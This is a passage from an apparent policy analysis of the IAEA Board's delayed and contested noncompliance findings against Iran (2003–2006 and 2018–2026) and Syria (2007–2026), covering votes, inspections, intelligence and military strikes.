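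In the first half of 2005, the Agency issued no written report on Iran, for the first time in two years. According to Findlay, this was because ElBaradei, with European support, wanted to give the agreement time to work. Goldschmidt, who then headed the Department of Safeguards, briefed the governors orally in March and June. He told them, among other things, that Iran had been digging underground at its conversion plant in Isfahan without giving the Agency timely notice. Both meetings ended with conclusions by the chair.

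### Isfahan and the vote of September 2005

The Paris Agreement left the main disagreement unresolved. The Europeans wanted Iran to give up enrichment for good, while Iran wanted to keep at least the pilot plant and proposed in March 2005 to operate it. The Europeans refused, and Iran then demanded a new offer by July 31. The Europeans asked to wait until the newly elected president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, took office in August.

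On August 1, four days before the offer arrived, Iran told the Agency that it would restart the plant at Isfahan. The three European governments warned the next day that they would have "no option but to pursue other courses of action", in a reply quoted by Anna Langenbach, also of the James Martin Center. Iran started feeding ore concentrate into the plant and removed the Agency's seals. On August 11 the Board urged Iran by consensus to stop and asked ElBaradei to report by September 3.

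The Isfahan plant was an odd trigger for a finding of noncompliance, because Iran broke no safeguards rule by running it. The Agency had known about the plant since 2000, and the safeguards agreement allowed Iran to operate it under inspection. Iran also argued that conversion was separate from enrichment and so fell outside the suspension. The Europeans' view was that Iran had broken the Paris Agreement, a political promise that was not legally binding.

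The legal case against Iran had not grown much stronger over the previous year either. In his report of September 2, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), ElBaradei repeated the long list of failures from November 2004 and added only the late notice about the digging. Laboratory tests on centrifuge parts that another country had handed over tended to support Iran's claim that most of the highly enriched uranium particles had come in on imported equipment.

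The Europeans now joined the United States in seeking an immediate report to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures* describes several days of intensive bargaining over their draft. Russia and China argued that the Agency could resolve the matter itself, and other governors wanted to give diplomacy more time. The sponsors dropped the immediate report and wrote that the Board would settle its "timing and content" later. They also dropped a requirement that ElBaradei report back by November, fearing that even this deadline would be a "deal breaker" for some members. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, said they had changed the draft to meet the concerns of "our international partners".

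On September 24 the Board adopted the resolution (GOV/2005/77) by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Venezuela voted against. Russia and China abstained, along with Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan and seven others. India, which Iran had counted on, voted in favor. In the first operative paragraph, the Board found that Iran's breaches, "as detailed in GOV/2003/75", constituted noncompliance. The resolution kept one reference to the Security Council from the tougher draft, stating that Iran's record raised questions within the Council's competence.

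### From the finding to the Security Council

The Board did not report Iran to the Council at its November meeting, because Russia had offered to enrich uranium for Iran in a joint venture on Russian soil. Meanwhile, Iran had shown the inspectors 15 pages that described how to cast and machine enriched uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape used in nuclear weapons.

Iran rejected the Russian plan, and in January 2006 it began removing the Agency's seals from centrifuge equipment at Natanz. On February 4 a special session of the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to have ElBaradei report the case to the Security Council. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. The resolution still did not use the word "non-compliance" or cite the relevant article of the Statute. ElBaradei was to send the Council the Board's decisions at once and his next report after the Board had seen it in March,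 so the Board kept control of the case. Findlay thinks the Board's politics would not have allowed a more direct text.

### Why the Board waited

Iran's agreements with three European governments explain the timing better than anything else does. The Board twice set a date for judgment, and both times Iran reached an agreement with the three governments shortly before that date. The Board let almost two years pass while one agreement or the other was in force or being repaired, but it found Iran in noncompliance within 54 days of the second agreement's collapse in August 2005.

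The European votes mattered because the Non-Aligned Movement held 15 of the Board's 35 seats in 2005, by Langenbach's count. If all 15 members had voted against a finding, along with Russia and China, it could have passed only by 18 votes to 17, with the support of every other governor. Non-Aligned opposition could therefore block a finding only while the Europeans held back. In the end, most of the movement's members abstained or voted in favor, perhaps because Iran had restarted Isfahan against the Board's repeated requests. Peter Jenkins, the British governor at the time, believes that the majority would have been larger if Iran had not spent two years correcting its breaches.

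The Board's habit of deciding by consensus probably delayed the finding less than it seems to have. It softened the language, as in March 2004, when the Board looked for a text that both the United States and Iran could accept, and it spared the governors from taking sides in public. But the Board had voted on Iraq in 1991 and on North Korea in 1993, and it voted on Iran as soon as the Americans and Europeans wanted the same thing. Before that, the United States would have risked losing if it had forced a vote, and a loss would have hurt its case more than another mild resolution.

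The effect of fear of another war is harder to measure. The United States had invaded Iraq in March 2003, three months before ElBaradei's first written report on Iran, and governors worried that a finding would become the pretext for invading Iran. Bolton's memoirs suggest that the worry had some basis. He wrote that taking Iran to the Security Council would at least "check the IAEA/UN box" before the United States did whatever else proved necessary. The best evidence that fear changed anyone's conduct concerns ElBaradei. He and Hans Blix, who led the other inspection team in Iraq, had not been able to prevent the invasion, and people sympathetic to him say that he wanted to leave time for diplomacy over Iran. American troops were still in Iraq when the Board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005, so the fear can help explain the Board's early caution but hardly the timing of its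 finding.

ElBaradei has been blamed more than he deserves for avoiding the word "non-compliance." He said he did not want to prejudice the Board, and he feared that Iran would leave the treaty, as North Korea had, if pushed too hard. Olli Heinonen, a former inspector, says certain governments pressed the Secretariat to leave the word out. Australia's delegation complained that the Secretariat had let politics into what should have been a technical judgment. Findlay replies that using a disputed term would also have looked political. He is persuasive about the wording, because the Board found both Libya and Iran in noncompliance based on reports that referred only to breaches.

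Jenkins says that in the weeks before the vote ElBaradei, the Director General, "made no secret" of his wish to stop the governors from finding Iran in noncompliance, and that he argued against the finding in private. Findlay doubts that this lobbying changed Non-Aligned votes, since those governments had their own reasons to protect Iran. If Jenkins's account is right, an official who was supposed to supply the facts was also trying to influence the governors' decision.

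Incomplete evidence also explains little of the delay. Inspectors kept learning important things until the end of 2005, and a cautious governor could always point to samples still in the laboratory. But the unfinished work mostly concerned whether Iran had a hidden weapons program or more undeclared material, and the Board had not answered that question when it finally acted. It said in its resolution that it was uncertain of Iran's motives and that the Agency could not yet rule out undeclared activities. If the governors had been waiting for the investigation to end, they would have waited longer. Faster inspectors would not have shortened the 684 days by much, because the breaches on which the Board relied were documented before those days began.

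The United States added to the delay by treating a finding of noncompliance as the automatic first step to the Security Council. This gave every government that wanted to keep Iran's case out of the Council a reason to resist the finding as well. The compromise of September 2005 separated the finding from the referral. The evidence would have allowed the same compromise in November 2003.

### What the delay cost

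Gerami and Goldschmidt argue that the delay let Iran advance its program and postponed a binding order to suspend enrichment. Because Iran had only promised to suspend, it could dispute what the promise covered, and it did so repeatedly. In June 2004 it claimed that it was free to produce uranium gas because this was not on its list of suspended activities. In August 2005 it used a similar argument for Isfahan. The Congressional Research Service reported that some observers thought that, without a finding of noncompliance, Iran was free "to set the terms of engagement". The Board itself described the suspension as voluntary and not legally binding.

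Parts of the program moved forward in those years. Iran built up its conversion plant and made centrifuges for part of 2004. It also kept building a heavy-water reactor after the Board asked it to reconsider, and had poured the foundation by 2005. American officials estimated that the finished reactor could produce enough plutonium for one to three weapons a year.

The three European governments and ElBaradei still supported negotiation in September 2005. The governments were the main drafters of that month's resolution, which condemned Iran's concealment but also called on it to return to a negotiating process that had "made good progress in the last two years". After the vote, ElBaradei told reporters that he was "encouraged" because the Board had left room for diplomacy. "The ball now is with Iran," he said. Crail and du Preez had made a fuller case for patience in June 2004. They argued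 that Security Council action would strengthen the hardliners in Tehran, who wanted to stop cooperating with the Agency and leave the treaty, and that Iran would probably ignore anything weaker than a binding resolution.

What happened at Natanz supports the case for the talks. Iran shut down the pilot plant in late 2003 and did not begin removing the seals there until January 2006. It also stopped work on the much larger plant next to it, which was planned for 50,000 centrifuges. In effect, the Europeans had obtained an interim measure, a halt before any finding of noncompliance, but Iran had agreed to it and could end it at any time. During the halt, Iran also let inspectors work as if the Additional Protocol were in force, which is how they learned much of what they reported.

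A binding order worked no better when it came. In July 2006 the Security Council gave Iran one month to suspend enrichment, and in December it imposed the first sanctions. The Congressional Research Service counts six resolutions in all. Iran never indicated that it would accept the demand. If the Board had reported Iran in November 2003 and the Council had moved as fast as it did in 2006, the order would have come in about May 2004, some two years sooner. That estimate is optimistic because the Council had just split over Iraq. It is also unclear why Iran would have obeyed in 2004 an order it ignored in 2006, so on this point the argument that the delay did harm is weak.

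Supporters of an early report can point to Libya, which the Board reported to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and which was not punished. But Libya was already giving up its program, whereas Bolton wanted Iran's case sent to the Council so that it could try to impose sanctions. Iran had no reason to believe that a report made for information would lead to nothing more.

Iran's behavior after September 2005 is a better guide. Immediately after the finding, its officials threatened to stop applying the Additional Protocol and suggested that Iran might leave the treaty if the Board reported it to the Security Council. Within days Ali Larijani, Rouhani's successor, said that nothing had been decided yet about the Protocol. Over the following weeks Iran gave inspectors more documents, let them interview a senior nuclear official and allowed them greater access to Parchin,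 a military site where they suspected weapons work. It stopped applying the Protocol only after the Board voted to report it in February 2006, and even then it stayed in the treaty and its declared plants remained under inspection.

The finding by itself, then, did the inspectors very little harm, while the report to the Security Council lost them the wider access that had been most useful to them. The Europeans had some reason to fear losing that access if Iran's case went to New York in 2003. They had much less reason to hold back the finding, although Khatami's warning that November means nobody could have been sure of this at the time. By waiting until Isfahan restarted, the Board also made it easy for Iran to complain. Iran's foreign minister called the resolution "illegal, illogical and politically motivated". The breaches were real and the Board had every right to judge them, but it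 did so only after Iran had resumed work that its safeguards agreement allowed.

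## Syria from 2007 to 2011, a slow investigation and a quick vote

Iran delayed a finding of noncompliance by making agreements with European governments. Syria made no such agreement, yet its case took longer because the Secretariat spent more than three years on it before delivering a report that enough governors would act on. In that time, inspectors visited the main site, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria, only once. The IAEA calls the site Dair Alzour, and most other writers call it Al Kibar.

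### What Israel and the United States withheld

About six months before bombing the building, Israel found out what it was. According to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026), which retells an account by the writer David Makovsky, Israeli agents entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, in early March 2007 and copied files from his computer while he was at a meeting of the IAEA's Board of Governors. The files included photographs of the building's interior, which looked like that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. On March 8 the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, took the material to Prime Minister Ehud Olmert. Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site. Bush preferred to expose the project and apply diplomatic pressure, which Olmert thought would not be enough.

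Neither government told the Agency. *Syria's Nuclear Transgressions* (Hibbs, 2011) explains that they expected the Agency to raise the matter with Damascus, and feared that Syria would then declare the reactor to prevent an attack. The declaration would have come years late and exposed a breach, but it would have given inspectors access to the reactor and made it much harder for Israel to justify bombing it. That would have been a good result for the safeguards system, since the reactor had not yet produced any plutonium. But Israeli intelligence believed the reactor was about two months from starting up, and Israel was not willing to depend on inspectors.

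The two governments kept quiet after the strike as well. Hibbs, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that the Agency worked for the first six months without significant cooperation from either. On April 24, 2008, the United States handed over its evidence, 413 days after Olmert had seen the photographs.

Syria cleared the site in seven weeks. It covered parts of the ruin, removed much of the equipment and material, and demolished and buried the rest. By the time the Agency knew what to look for, the ruins had been gone for about six months. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (GOV/2011/30, May 24, 2011), Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded Mohamed ElBaradei as Director General in late 2009, regretted that the Agency had not received the information in time and that Israel had used force before inspectors could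 establish the facts.

### One visit, in June 2008

On June 2, 2008, ElBaradei told the Board that the building had allegedly been a reactor that was not yet running and contained no nuclear material. The Agency later received further allegations that the reactor was of the Yongbyon type and that North Korea had helped build it. Reactors of this type use graphite to slow down neutrons, so they can run on natural uranium, and they are a good source of plutonium. Three other sites in Syria were allegedly connected with the project.

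Inspectors visited Dair Alzour later in June, took samples, and asked for documents about the site and the three other places. They also asked why Syrian organizations had tried to buy pumping equipment and large amounts of graphite and barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. The samples contained particles of natural uranium that had been through chemical processing, although Syria had declared no nuclear material at the site. They also contained graphite and stainless steel, but the graphite particles were too small for the laboratory to test whether they were pure enough for a reactor, and the types of steel had other uses.

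Syria answered most of the Agency's questions but supplied no documents to support its answers. The Agency checked the answers against its own observations and satellite images.

| What Syria said | What the Agency reported in 2011 |
|---|---|
| The building had a missile-related purpose | Its layout, materials and openings did not suit assembling, storing or launching missiles, and missile work would not need so much river water |
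| The area had too little electricity for a reactor | The site had buried high-voltage equipment, and its pumps, all of them running during the visit, used a good part of what a reactor would need |
| The river pumps served a civilian water treatment plant 5 kilometers away | Before the strike the pipes led to the building, and another pipe led back to the river; Syria connected the pumps to the plant only afterwards |
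| The uranium came from Israel's missiles | The shape and distribution of the particles made this improbable |
| The barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals | The shipping papers gave its purpose as acid filtration, and Syria's Atomic Energy Commission stopped the deliveries after the strike |

The water pipes were the best evidence against Syria's account. Syria's description of the pumps was accurate by the time inspectors arrived, but older satellite images showed that it had not been before the bombing. Othman continued his denials, and in February 2009 he rejected the Agency's conclusion about the uranium and denied that the samples contained any graphite.

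### Ten reports without a finding

Between November 2008 and February 2011 the Secretariat sent the Board ten written reports on Syria. It repeatedly asked Syria for documents about the building, access to the debris and the salvaged equipment, another visit to Dair Alzour, and a first visit to the three other places. Syria replied that all four sites were military and non-nuclear, so its safeguards agreement did not oblige it to say more. The Agency answered that agreements like Syria's contain no exception for military sites. It offered to arrange visits in a way that would protect Syria's secrets, but Syria did not take up the offer.

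Syria kept inspectors out of the places that mattered most, but it eventually cooperated on a smaller matter. In 2008 and 2009 inspectors found uranium particles of an undeclared type at a small declared research reactor. Syria first blamed laboratory reference materials or a transport container, but the Agency's samples did not support either explanation. In November 2009 Syria admitted that its scientists had processed tens of grams of uranium there without reporting it. The uranium came from a pilot plant at Homs, which the Agency had helped to set up. After more contradictions, the two sides agreed on a plan in September 2010, and inspectors visited Homs on April 1, 2011. The results fitted Syria's latest explanation, and the Secretariat sent the matter back to routine inspections.

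The Board could have acted on Syria's refusal alone under paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement. It had done so against North Korea in 1993, 35 days after demanding access for a special inspection. If the Board had adopted Pierre Goldschmidt's November 2008 proposal to give Syria 30 days, it could have voted at its regular March 2009 meeting, more than two years before it did.

Neither ElBaradei nor Amano ever requested a special inspection. Analyses in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Syria* collection called for one in 2010 and argued in February 2011 that the agreement on Homs was no substitute. The United States also urged Amano to request one, but Hibbs writes that he ruled it out because of the political risk if Syria refused. That worry was reasonable, since North Korea had responded to such a request by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation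 Treaty. But Syria was already refusing the same access informally, and a formal refusal would have given the Board a clear reason to act.

Few governments pressed for action. The building was gone, so the case did not seem urgent. The United States, Israel and European governments hoped to draw Syria away from its alliance with Iran, and Israel was also trying to negotiate with Damascus. When Barack Obama became president in 2009, he restrained American officials who wanted to increase pressure in Vienna. Many governors also feared that a crisis over Syria would distract from Iran, whose nuclear program was still growing. Hibbs concludes that the Agency was not really dithering, because its member states were in no hurry either.

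He is right about the member states, but the Secretariat also held back. It did not want to declare the building a reactor on the strength of other governments' intelligence. Iraq had shown the danger of doing so, because the United States invaded in 2003 after claiming that Iraq was rebuilding a nuclear weapons program that the Agency had concluded was over. In Syria, the accusation came from the United States and from Israel, which had destroyed the evidence. When Amano took office, he gave Syria more time to respond before drawing his own conclusion.

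### "Very likely" a reactor

Amano wrote to Syria's foreign minister on November 18, 2010, asking for prompt access to information and places. The minister replied in February 2011 that Othman would continue to work with the Agency, but this led to no progress. In May Amano stopped waiting and reported what the Agency could conclude without Syria's help.

His staff began with commercial satellite images from 2001 to 2007, which showed that the building had about the same dimensions as the reactor at Yongbyon. Images from two member states, taken shortly after the strike, showed the inside of the ruin, where analysts identified a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield, a containment structure and a pond for used fuel. The Agency bought a radar image from the same period to check these images, and it was consistent with them as far as its resolution allowed. Another photograph from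 a member state indicated that Syria had added walls and roof sections to disguise the building's shape.

The United States had also published photographs of what it said was the reactor vessel, and the Agency found them compatible with its own estimate of the containment structure's size. From all the material, it estimated that the core had 843 fuel channels and a thermal power of at least 25 megawatts, and it calculated that the river pumps could cool a reactor of that power. A 1994 Syrian study by Othman's commission helped show that the ground was stable enough for a heavy building.

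The report concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. A footnote explains that the Agency has to draw reasonable inferences from all the available information, because absolute proof that a state has kept or broken its agreement is impossible. The Agency has recognized this since its early years of inspecting whole national programs. It said that it had too little information to assess what the three other places were for.

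Almost every dated piece of evidence in the report comes from June 2008 or earlier. Hibbs says member states, above all the United States, were still supplying intelligence after August 2009, so Amano may have had better material than ElBaradei. Even so, the Agency could probably have made much of this case by the end of 2008. For much of the 1,356 days counted as investigation, inspectors learned little and nobody was ready to draw a conclusion. How the IAEA reached its conclusion matters more for an AI agency than when it did, since an AI agency might also have to judge a site it could not enter.

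### The vote of June 9, 2011

The United States had been lobbying for a resolution for months, but at the March 2011 meeting many governors, including some of its European allies, still thought it premature. By June, Amano had put the Secretariat's own judgment behind the accusation, and a popular uprising was isolating President Bashar al-Assad. Diplomats told reluctant governors that it was time "to wipe the slate clean" and refer the case to the Security Council.

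On May 26, two days after the report, Syria promised Amano full cooperation. Iran had used the same tactic successfully in 2003 and 2004, but it had made its promises in agreements with European governments. Some European and developing countries considered giving Syria a last chance. The Board took note of the promise and called on Syria to keep it, but still voted to find Syria in noncompliance.

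In *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) (GOV/2011/41), the IAEA Board found Syria in noncompliance (first operative paragraph) and decided to report it to all member states, the Security Council and the General Assembly (third operative paragraph). It cited Article XII.C of the Statute for both decisions. The Board had needed two resolutions to take these steps over Iran. The vote was 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, and Russia and China voted against. Fewer than half of the 35 governors voted in favor, but the resolution passed because abstentions do not count under the Board's rules.

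Syria had agreed to give the Agency design information as soon as it decided to build a nuclear plant, so it could not argue, as Iran had in 2003, that an older arrangement let it build in secret. If the building was a reactor, Syria had broken its agreement, whether or not any uranium had reached the site.

The finding therefore depended on what the building had been, which made the wording of Amano's report important. An early American draft would have cited Syria for failing to cooperate with the investigation. Nobody could seriously dispute that, and the Board would not have had to make a judgment about a building that no longer existed. It is unclear why the sponsors changed the text. The final version made a more serious finding on weaker evidence, and governors who did not want to vote for it took advantage of that weakness.

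### The abstainers' objections

Members of the Non-Aligned Movement objected that "very likely" was not strong enough to support a finding. Hibbs's *The IAEA and Syria* (2011), written a week after the vote, replies that the Agency had told these states in May that its safeguards experts were virtually certain, and that cautious lawyers had added the qualification. The footnote on reasonable inferences is a better reply, because it does not depend on a private assurance. If the Board demanded certainty, it could not find against a state that had destroyed the evidence, and states with something to hide would learn to clear their sites quickly.

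Ambassadors from the movement described most of the abstentions as a vote of no confidence in Amano and in IAEA safeguards. The case had begun with American intelligence, and no inspector had been to Dair Alzour for three years. The Agency could say it had taken the uranium samples itself, examined the pumps on site and bought its own images. But this evidence supported the accusation without proving it, and the clearest views of the inside of the building had come from member states. Hibbs calls this lack of trust the most fundamental obstacle to any future finding and thinks it will take a long time to fix.

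A third group doubted that a destroyed building could threaten international peace, which is the Security Council's responsibility. Hibbs reports that even some supporters of the resolution were uneasy about this part of the American case. As grounds for concern, the resolution cited Syria's concealment, its procurement, the uranium particles, and the lack of confidence that its nuclear program was entirely peaceful. Those grounds were reasonable because, although Israel had destroyed the reactor, nobody outside Syria knew whether there was fuel for it or where that fuel was.

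Some objections were political. Russia had a comfortable relationship with Assad, and it resented NATO's support for regime change in Libya that spring. Hibbs argues that politics had so much room because there was no agreed definition of noncompliance. He suggests that a panel of experts could draft one, but warns that a strict definition might miss an unusual case or show cheating states how far they could go.

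He also asked whether the vote would set a pattern in which the Agency confirms intelligence from open sources and the Board makes a finding without waiting for access. The Board did not make another finding of noncompliance until June 2025, against Iran.

The Security Council discussed Syria behind closed doors in July 2011 and adopted no resolution. Hibbs had predicted that the Council would not act when Russia and China voted in Vienna against reporting Syria to it, and he thought Syria's promise of cooperation had made immediate action even less likely. Assad's government did not remedy the breach.

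### What inspectors found after Assad

In 2024, inspectors took samples at the three other places. Shetty (2025) quotes Rafael Grossi, now the Director General, as telling the Board that one place had yielded a significant number of processed natural uranium particles. Some were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step on the way to reactor fuel. Rebels overthrew Assad that December. *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites* (Kroepke, 2025) describes a June 2025 meeting in Damascus at which the new authorities agreed to open the sites. But they said they had no information that could explain the particles, the Jerusalem Post reported in September 2025.

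On July 17, 2026, Syria wrote to the Agency about a larger discovery at an undeclared site and invited it to inspect. Grossi visited on August 17 and 18 (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). He told reporters that the team had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). Inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, of which some 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste. *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (Axios, 2026) mentions another site that held large quantities of graphite.

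Excavators working with the Agency uncovered the underground remains at Dair Alzour. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports that inspectors went there on August 29 and confirmed that the cooling infrastructure was consistent with a reactor's. The Agency could now also say what the three other sites were for. One was for converting uranium or making fuel. The other two had stored construction materials, and Syria had planned to use one of them for reprocessing.

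In its report of September 1, 2026, the Agency dropped the "very likely" from its 2011 judgment. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, quotes the Agency's conclusion that it was "able to establish" that the former authorities had failed to report nuclear material, facilities and activities, including the reactor, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store. The new government had reasons to expose its predecessor, as Romania's had in 1992, but a motive to discredit Assad does not explain 55 tonnes of fuel rods behind a wall. The Agency had reached the right judgment in 2011 without seeing the fuel.

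The discoveries also strengthen the case for the special inspection that neither Director General requested. Traces of uranium processing were still there in 2024, 16 years after the Agency first asked about the three places, so inspectors would probably have found them in 2008 or 2009. They might not have found the fuel, which turned up at a site that was not on their list. Syria might also have refused the inspection, but that would have given the Board grounds for a finding two years earlier.

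This evidence does not settle what Assad wanted the plutonium for. Grossi called the reactor very efficient at producing material for weapons but said that intentions "cannot be judged". Arab News' *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* reports that Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, told AFP there was no evidence of a weapons program in Syria. He thought the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea, possibly for sale to someone else. The Board did not find in 2011 that Syria was building a bomb, so his doubts do not contradict its finding.

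On September 9, 2026, the Board ended the case without a dissenting vote. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past secret nuclear activities* (2026) reports that delegates applauded. The resolution, proposed by four Arab states, terminated the provisions of the 2011 resolution and commended the new authorities for resolving Syria's noncompliance, which had taken 15 years and the fall of a government. Until then the uranium had been outside safeguards, and the finding of noncompliance had not brought inspectors any closer to it. Farrey (2026), in *Syria*, the British statement to the meeting, defended the Board's decision to keep the case open for so long and asked the Agency to keep trying to find out where the material had come from.

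## Iran from 2018 to 2026, a quick finding and a late report to the Security Council

The Board found Iran in noncompliance on June 12, 2025, 12 days after the Secretariat's concluding report. It didn't decide to report Iran to the Security Council until September 9, 2026, 454 days later and the same day it closed Syria's case. There had also been a long wait before the Secretariat's report.

### Five years of unanswered questions

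In September 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that Iran was hiding nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran. IAEA inspectors took samples there in early 2019 and found particles of chemically processed uranium at the site, which Iran had never declared. The Agency asked for an explanation and soon had similar questions about three other sites. According to an AP dispatch in Newsday, Iran has given no "technically credible answers" since 2019 about where the material came from or where it is now. Western officials suspect that the traces come from a secret weapons program that Iran ran until 2003.

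In early 2020 Iran refused to let inspectors into two of the places. The Board passed its first resolution on the inquiry on June 19, 2020, and by the end of September inspectors had visited both. The pressure got inspectors in but did not produce an explanation. The IAEA lists further resolutions in June and November 2022 and in June 2024, which did not produce one either.

Governments that hoped to revive the 2015 nuclear deal had a reason to go slowly. Iran had limited its program in return for sanctions relief, but the United States left the deal in 2018. In the 2022 talks, Iran wanted the IAEA to close its inquiry as part of any agreement to restore the deal. The Board's resolutions also asked Iran to cooperate but set no date for the governors to judge whether it had, so Iran faced few consequences for ignoring them.

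### A deadline for the Secretariat

The governors changed their approach on November 21, 2024, when they asked Rafael Grossi, the Director General, for a comprehensive assessment of the inquiry by the spring of 2025. They also repeated their "profound concern" that Iran had not taken steps they had already called "essential and urgent". Grossi delivered the assessment 191 days later, on May 31, as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) (GOV/2025/25).

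The Board's 2024 deadline bound the Secretariat, whereas its September 2003 deadline had bound Iran, which met it with admissions and promises that governors could treat as progress. Iran could no longer put off the judgment by withholding answers, because the Secretariat could report that it had received none and draw its conclusions from the samples, satellite images and documents it already had. Yukiya Amano had done much the same over Syria in 2011, but he chose the timing himself, after years of waiting.

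A report alone does not make governors vote, however. In 2003 the Board also asked for a report that would let it reach "definitive conclusions", received it on time, and then took 684 days to find Iran in noncompliance. The big difference in 2025 was that France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had held back the earlier finding, now wanted one and drafted it with the United States. Their power to restore UN sanctions under the 2015 deal was also due to expire that October. The requested report gave governments that were already close to acting a date and an agreed set of facts. It would probably have helped a divided group much less.

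In the report the Agency concluded that three of the four places had belonged to an undeclared nuclear program that Iran ran until the early 2000s. In its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) (GOV/2025/38), the Board cited Iran's lack of credible explanations for the particles, its failure to say where nuclear material and contaminated equipment had gone, and its refusal to apply the rule on early notice of new plants. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against.

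The Board did not report its finding to the Security Council. It left the "timing and content" of the report for later, the same wording it had used for Iran in 2005. AFP described the vote as a warning before a possible referral.

### Whether the finding led to the strikes

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, June 13, and the United States attacked three of them on June 22. Al-Manar, a Lebanese television station that belongs to Hezbollah, translated Iranian media reports in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* (2026), which claims that "unfounded warnings" from the IAEA came before the attacks of June 2025 and February 2026, and that the attackers used the warnings to try to justify the attacks.

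The accusation is understandable given the timing, and because the United States sponsored the finding and then bombed Iran ten days later. But Israel had planned its attack before the finding. Netanyahu said on June 13 that he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had originally meant to strike at the end of April 2025, a month before the Secretariat delivered its report. President Donald Trump had given Iran 60 days to reach a deal, and he noted that the attack came on day 61. Netanyahu had an interest in making the operation look long prepared, but a campaign on that scale takes far more than a day to organize.

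The accusation also doesn't match the subject of the finding well. The Board condemned Iran for failing to explain traces of old nuclear work, while Israel justified its attack mainly by citing Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium and its alleged recent steps toward a bomb. Grossi told CNN a few days after the attack that the Agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. The attacks that began on February 28, 2026, came eight months after the Board's only finding in the case, so the attackers did not need a new one.

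The evidence therefore does not support the claim that the finding caused the strikes or set their date. The finding more plausibly made them easier to defend in public, though nobody can show how much. Either way, the Agency suffered for its association with the strikes. Iran's parliament voted on June 25 to suspend cooperation with it, as UN News (2025) reported, and the president signed the law a week later. Because the finding came only a day before the first bombs, it is hard to tell which weighed more with the lawmakers.

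### Five meetings without a report

When the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom introduced the resolution of September 2026, they said that in June 2025 there had been a "strong, shared desire" to give Iran more time (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). They then listed each later meeting at which the Board had put off its report.

| Board meeting | Circumstances | What the Board did | Vote (for, against, abstaining) |
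|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The Secretariat had just delivered its assessment | Found noncompliance, deferred the report to the Security Council | 19–3–11 |
| September 2025 | Iran and the Agency signed an agreement on inspections | Deferred | no vote on reporting |
| November 2025 | UN sanctions had returned | Demanded information, deferred | 19–3–12 |
| March 2026 | The United States and Israel had resumed their strikes | Deferred | no vote on reporting |
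| June 2026 | The United States and Iran were negotiating | Demanded information and access, deferred | 21–3–10 |
| September 2026 | The negotiations had broken down | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23–3–8 |

The sponsors' wish to give Iran time explains the first deferral, but events after June 13 quickly changed what they were waiting for. The Agency stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and withdrew all its inspectors from Iran at the end of June for their safety. From then on the governors wanted access to the bombed plants and an account of Iran's enriched uranium, as well as answers about the old traces. Grossi's report of November 13, 2026, gives a dated chronology of what followed, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in condensed form as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

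On September 9, 2025, while the governors were meeting in Vienna, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how the Agency would announce and carry out inspections at all of Iran's declared facilities, including the bombed ones. A report to the Security Council that week would have endangered the agreement before anyone had tried it. Iran had also escaped judgment in 2003 and 2004 by reaching agreements shortly before the Board met. Those were with European governments, whereas this one was with the Agency itself, which had strong reasons to want its inspectors back.

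UN sanctions returned that same month without the Board's involvement. In August, the three European governments had used a clause of the 2015 deal to bring back the Security Council's earlier measures, and since September 28, 2025, the IAEA has treated six old resolutions on Iran as in force again. One of them requires Iran to suspend enrichment. A report to the Council therefore had much less practical purpose, since the Board usually reports a state to obtain demands like that.

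In November the governors went further and passed a resolution asking Grossi to report before each quarterly meeting on Iran's uranium stock and centrifuges, and on how far Iran was carrying out the restored resolutions. The Security Council received these reports too, so it was already getting the facts without a formal report of noncompliance. Russia, China and Niger voted against the resolution, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). Iran canceled the Cairo agreement on the day of the vote, and *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) treats the cancellation as a response to the resolution. The Board therefore lost the agreement even though it had again chosen not to report Iran for noncompliance.

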